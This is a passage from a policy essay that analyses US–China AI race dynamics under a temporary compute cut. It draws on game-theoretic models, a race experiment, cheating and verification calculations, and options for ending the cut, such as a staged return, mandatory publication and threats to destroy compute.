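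Chinese developers probably fit that description better than that of a developer with no hope of catching up. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a company network in only one of ten attempts, but a government that expected to lose might still try an attack with a one-in-ten chance of success.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models both dangers together. Two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth less the more the winner takes. A catastrophe does harm C, which can be greater than 1. When the two states are nearly level, both race unless they think a catastrophe would be extremely harmful. When the gap is wide, there is a range of C in which the leader pauses because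 it expects to win anyway, while the follower races in the hope of overtaking it. At higher values of C, both pause.

In this model, a wide gap therefore makes the leader careful but not the follower. That is probably better than having both race, but the follower, which is still racing, has less to lose. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper argues that such a moratorium can be in a state's own interest.

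There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also paid more. Unsafe moves raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

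The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. People played no more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis, in which players who were ahead were less likely to make unsafe moves. It is statistically borderline, with a p-value of 0.048 in one version and 0.113 in another, and it disappears among players who had just made an unsafe move themselves. The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. An unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. If that carries over to AI, a rival's visible actions after the restart may matter more than how far behind it is. But setbacks in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

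### How much each side minds losing

More enmity never increases safety in these models, and official statements suggest that enmity between the United States and China is high. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) quotes the American National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which concluded in 2021 that the United States "must win the AI competition" with China. It also cites the Chinese government's aim, declared in 2017, of leading the world in AI by 2030. In line with these aims, the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and China has funded its own chip industry.

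Statements from 2026 are more specific about the lead. In objecting to a slowdown, President Trump assumes that America is ahead. China's Ministry of Commerce pointed to the short time between American and Chinese releases, which implies a narrow gap, though it was defending Moonshot rather than discussing a slowdown. A government that thinks it is ahead will want proof that a cut protects its lead. One that thinks it has nearly caught up may dislike an equal percentage cut because it would preserve its ten-to-one disadvantage in chips.

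US policy towards American companies also does not address how fast they develop AI. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race at all, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

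### Whether near-equals can agree

Rivals who are nearly level might accept a limit more easily, since neither has much of a lead to give up. Stafford and Trager study a version of this idea, a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technology and the follower stays out of the most dangerous research. If the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only when the gap is neither too large nor too small. A follower far behind can't threaten to win, so the leader has no reason to offer it anything. The early steps of AI research are also valuable in themselves, so even a distant follower may not want to stop.

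Paying the follower to stay out of the race works less well than sharing technology with it, because the leader can stop paying once it is far enough ahead, and the follower knows this from the start. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. The precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries get help with civilian nuclear power and agree not to build bombs. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have.

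Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, go further and describe a race in which the leader may wait for the follower. Two companies choose their speed at every moment, from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on an average measure of the disaster rate under racing, λ:

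- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), two level companies can't sustain a permanent slowdown.
- Between that and (1 − g) × α, both racing and restraint are stable.
- Above (1 − g) × α, restraint is stable and unconditional racing isn't.

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. In the restrained outcome, the leader may race for a while before it stops to wait. The follower runs at full speed until it catches up, and then both move at the speed of safety research.

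In the middle range, a leader can't bring about restraint by slowing down unilaterally. In an example with λ at 0.9, a leader facing a rival that will race regardless gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it waits and 0.3448 if it races immediately. This difference is small but enough to make the leader race. In this range, the two sides' expectations of each other matter more than the gap between them.

In this model, a compute cut could help even if it didn't change the lead. If safety research is too far behind, the leader never stops racing, because waiting for it to catch up would take too long. During a cut, safety research could catch up while the best models hardly improved, as long as it didn't need too many of the missing chips. Waiting might then be worthwhile when the companies restarted.

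Cheating on an agreed limit is more tempting when the competitors are closely matched. Gan models a US-Chinese pause and calculates how long the leader would have to respond if the follower secretly resumed. In the main example, a six-month lead lasts 12 months. It would last only 4.4 months if the follower had as much compute as the leader, and inspectors would have to be about 2.7 times as likely to detect the cheating in any given month. If the two countries are equal in capability, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, so whether the agreement can work depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. With Gan's illustrative figures, an agreement between equals can't work if a six-month lead is decisive, but can hold for about a year if it takes a twelve-month lead.

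A uniform cut would leave compute unequal, because the follower would still have a tenth of the leader's chips. The cut might bring the two closer in methods and models, but the follower still couldn't advance as fast as a developer with as many chips as the leader.

These models also differ on whether openness reduces the danger. With two bitter rivals whose capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if nobody knows how capable anyone is, and 67 percent if everybody does. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because rivals in Armstrong's model act only once and cannot respond to each other's choices. A cut already requires a register of chips and regular inspections, and the parties would be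 watching each other for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide.

### The day the chips come back

At the restart, developers can apply everything they have learned during the cut at full scale. The previous section's more plausible assumptions were that methods improve about twofold a year during a 90 percent cut, and that copying is worth a further two- to threefold to the follower. The leader's last model before the cut counts as 1:

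| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Best model after a two-year cut | 1 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| First full-size model after the restart, no new chips | 4 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| The same, if chip stocks kept growing 3.3-fold a year | 44 | 9 to 13 |

Once training restarts, the lead is between 3.3 and 5 in every row. It equals the old tenfold ratio of compute divided by the follower's gain from copying, and the restart tends to return it to that level whether it was smaller or larger during the cut. A follower that had stolen the leader's model would be level during the cut, but behind by a factor of 3.3 to 4 after one round of new training, because it has a tenth of the chips. A follower that had used hidden chips would lose that advantage too. The follower would fall back even more sharply if a ceiling had put both sides on the same compute. After a 99 percent cut, by contrast, the tenfold lead between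 the two old models could shrink to the same level.

When the cut ends, the ratio of compute between developers returns to its old level only if purchases during the cut haven't changed it. A limit on using chips doesn't automatically stop anyone from buying them. If the leader kept buying faster than the follower, the ratio could be nearly eighteen to one when the cut ends, just as it would have been without a cut.

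Even so, the leader would have very little time for safety checks before it started training. A large training run takes three or four months. If the leader spent that long on checks, the follower could catch up in the middle row, where its first full-size model is about as good as the leader's old one. In the bottom row, the follower would overtake the leader. A tenfold lead in effective compute was worth eight or nine months before the cut, but a leader that delays training at the restart has only roughly the three or four months of its rival's first run.

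How fast the best models would improve is disputed. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes, in which progress either jumps to where it would have been without the restriction or resumes at its old rate from where it stopped. AI Impacts expects something in between but doesn't know where. One test is to compare a huge training run today with the same run a few years later. If today's run would be nearly as good, compute is limiting progress, and idle chips are dangerous. If most of the extra compute would be wasted today, developers need to scale up gradually.

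There are good reasons to expect less than a full jump. A company will handle a training run ten times larger than any previous one better if it has recently done a smaller one. Better models also bring in money, attract staff and help with research, and a company that has gone without them for two years has missed those benefits. The table's figures also point to a partial jump. Without a cut, two years of 3.3-fold growth in chips and sixfold growth in methods would have multiplied the leader's effective compute by about 390. The 44-fold increase in the bottom row is far smaller, but it still equals about 15 months of ordinary progress and could arrive in a single training run. With no new chips, the jump is worth less than six months of progress. Whether chip factories keep supplying AI companies during the cut may therefore matter more than anything the laboratories do.

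AI Impacts doubts that history offers a good comparison for the end of a compute cut. OpenAI's fast progress in 2026 may be a partial comparison, if gw is right that it came from a two-year backlog of research. But OpenAI kept its chips, customers and staff throughout, so a restart after a real cut would probably go less smoothly.

The AI Futures Project calls compute that an agreement leaves unused "dry tinder" and worries that it could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves. Speed is a particular problem then because, as AI Impacts argues, time is most valuable when models are close to being dangerous and researchers can study them directly.

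Unused chips can also weaken the agreement before it ends. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months while both sides pause. The 12 months that the follower needs to catch up therefore shrink to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, although neither side's models have changed. The chance per month of catching a cheat has to be at least

0.38 ÷ months needed to catch up

and the two sides will pay for at most 0.056. The requirement passes that limit after almost 19 months, so a two-year cut would outlast the agreement behind it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to nearly 32 months. The payoffs behind these dates are invented, as Gan says plainly. The direction is more reliable, and it gives the parties a reason to restrict chip purchases as well as chip use.

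### Ways of ending the cut

A compute cut can end badly even if nobody plans it. AI Impacts lists several ways a limit on training could suddenly end, such as expiring without renewal, being struck down by a court, or being dropped by a government that panics about a foreign rival. A state that expects a sudden end will prepare to scale up training quickly. Restoring compute in stages would make the end of the cut more predictable.

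Buterin's switch would suit a staged return. The three bodies could sign for one week in ten, then two, then four, and keep doubling until the return was complete. If usable compute grew as fast as the world's stock did before the cut, a full return would take 23 months from a tenth of the original level and 46 from a hundredth. Doubling it every three months would take ten months from a tenth. Every developer's usable compute would rise by the same proportion, so the ratio between leader and follower would stay at ten to one. Developers could learn from each larger run before starting the next, and inspectors would have time to test the results. The signatories could also stop at any stage if somebody cheated, so both sides would still have something to lose. But followers would have longer to copy the leader's methods while the leader's own progress was still slow. Gradually raising a single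 compute ceiling for all developers is another option, but it would hold the leader back for longer than the follower.

Requiring laboratories to publish their research would deliberately narrow the gap between them. In Gan's model of competing companies, three laboratories race through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule limiting their speed would extend this period to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4 percent. If every laboratory had to publish its findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace voluntarily, because none could get ahead. The AI Futures Project favours publishing all AI research as part of an international deal, partly because this would make cheating easier to detect. It is less keen on the United States doing so alone.

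Publication, however, shares methods but not chips. If followers learned all of the leader's methods, worth a factor of about four, the leader would restart with an advantage of 2.5 to one, or roughly three index points. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead that small is the most dangerous case listed. Gan's laboratories are safe because they no longer gain anything by being fast, but a leader with ten times the chips could still win that way. Gan also acknowledges that real publication comes late and leaves things out. Publication therefore looks much better combined with a staged return than as a replacement for one.

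Publishing only safety research can also backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with fairly low enmity, both states hold back their most powerful technology when it has more than a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Below 17 percent, they deploy it at every opportunity. Research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start deploying the technology. When enmity is high, states may already be deploying it, in which case the same research would make them safer.

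The harshest remedy is a mutual threat to destroy compute. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, has the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. The plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's data centres, so that a collapse of the deal doesn't set off a race with years' worth of idle chips.

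Threatening a compute cut doesn't change the gap between the leader and the follower, but carrying it out might. If the leader started with 100 units of compute and the follower with 10, cutting each by 90 percent would keep the ratio at ten to one, while cutting each by nine units would leave the leader with 91 and the follower with 1. If both lost all their chips, the advantage would go to whichever side could replace them faster, probably the United States, given Nvidia's far larger output.

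A leader can threaten to destroy chips without having to join a race it fears, which is an advantage over the milder threat to start racing again. In Gan's model, a leader that thinks a race would probably end in catastrophe prefers to keep waiting even after it catches the follower cheating, so its threat to race isn't believable. But destroying chips would require an attack on another country's territory, or something close to one, and a nuclear power might retaliate with something worse than the destruction of compute.
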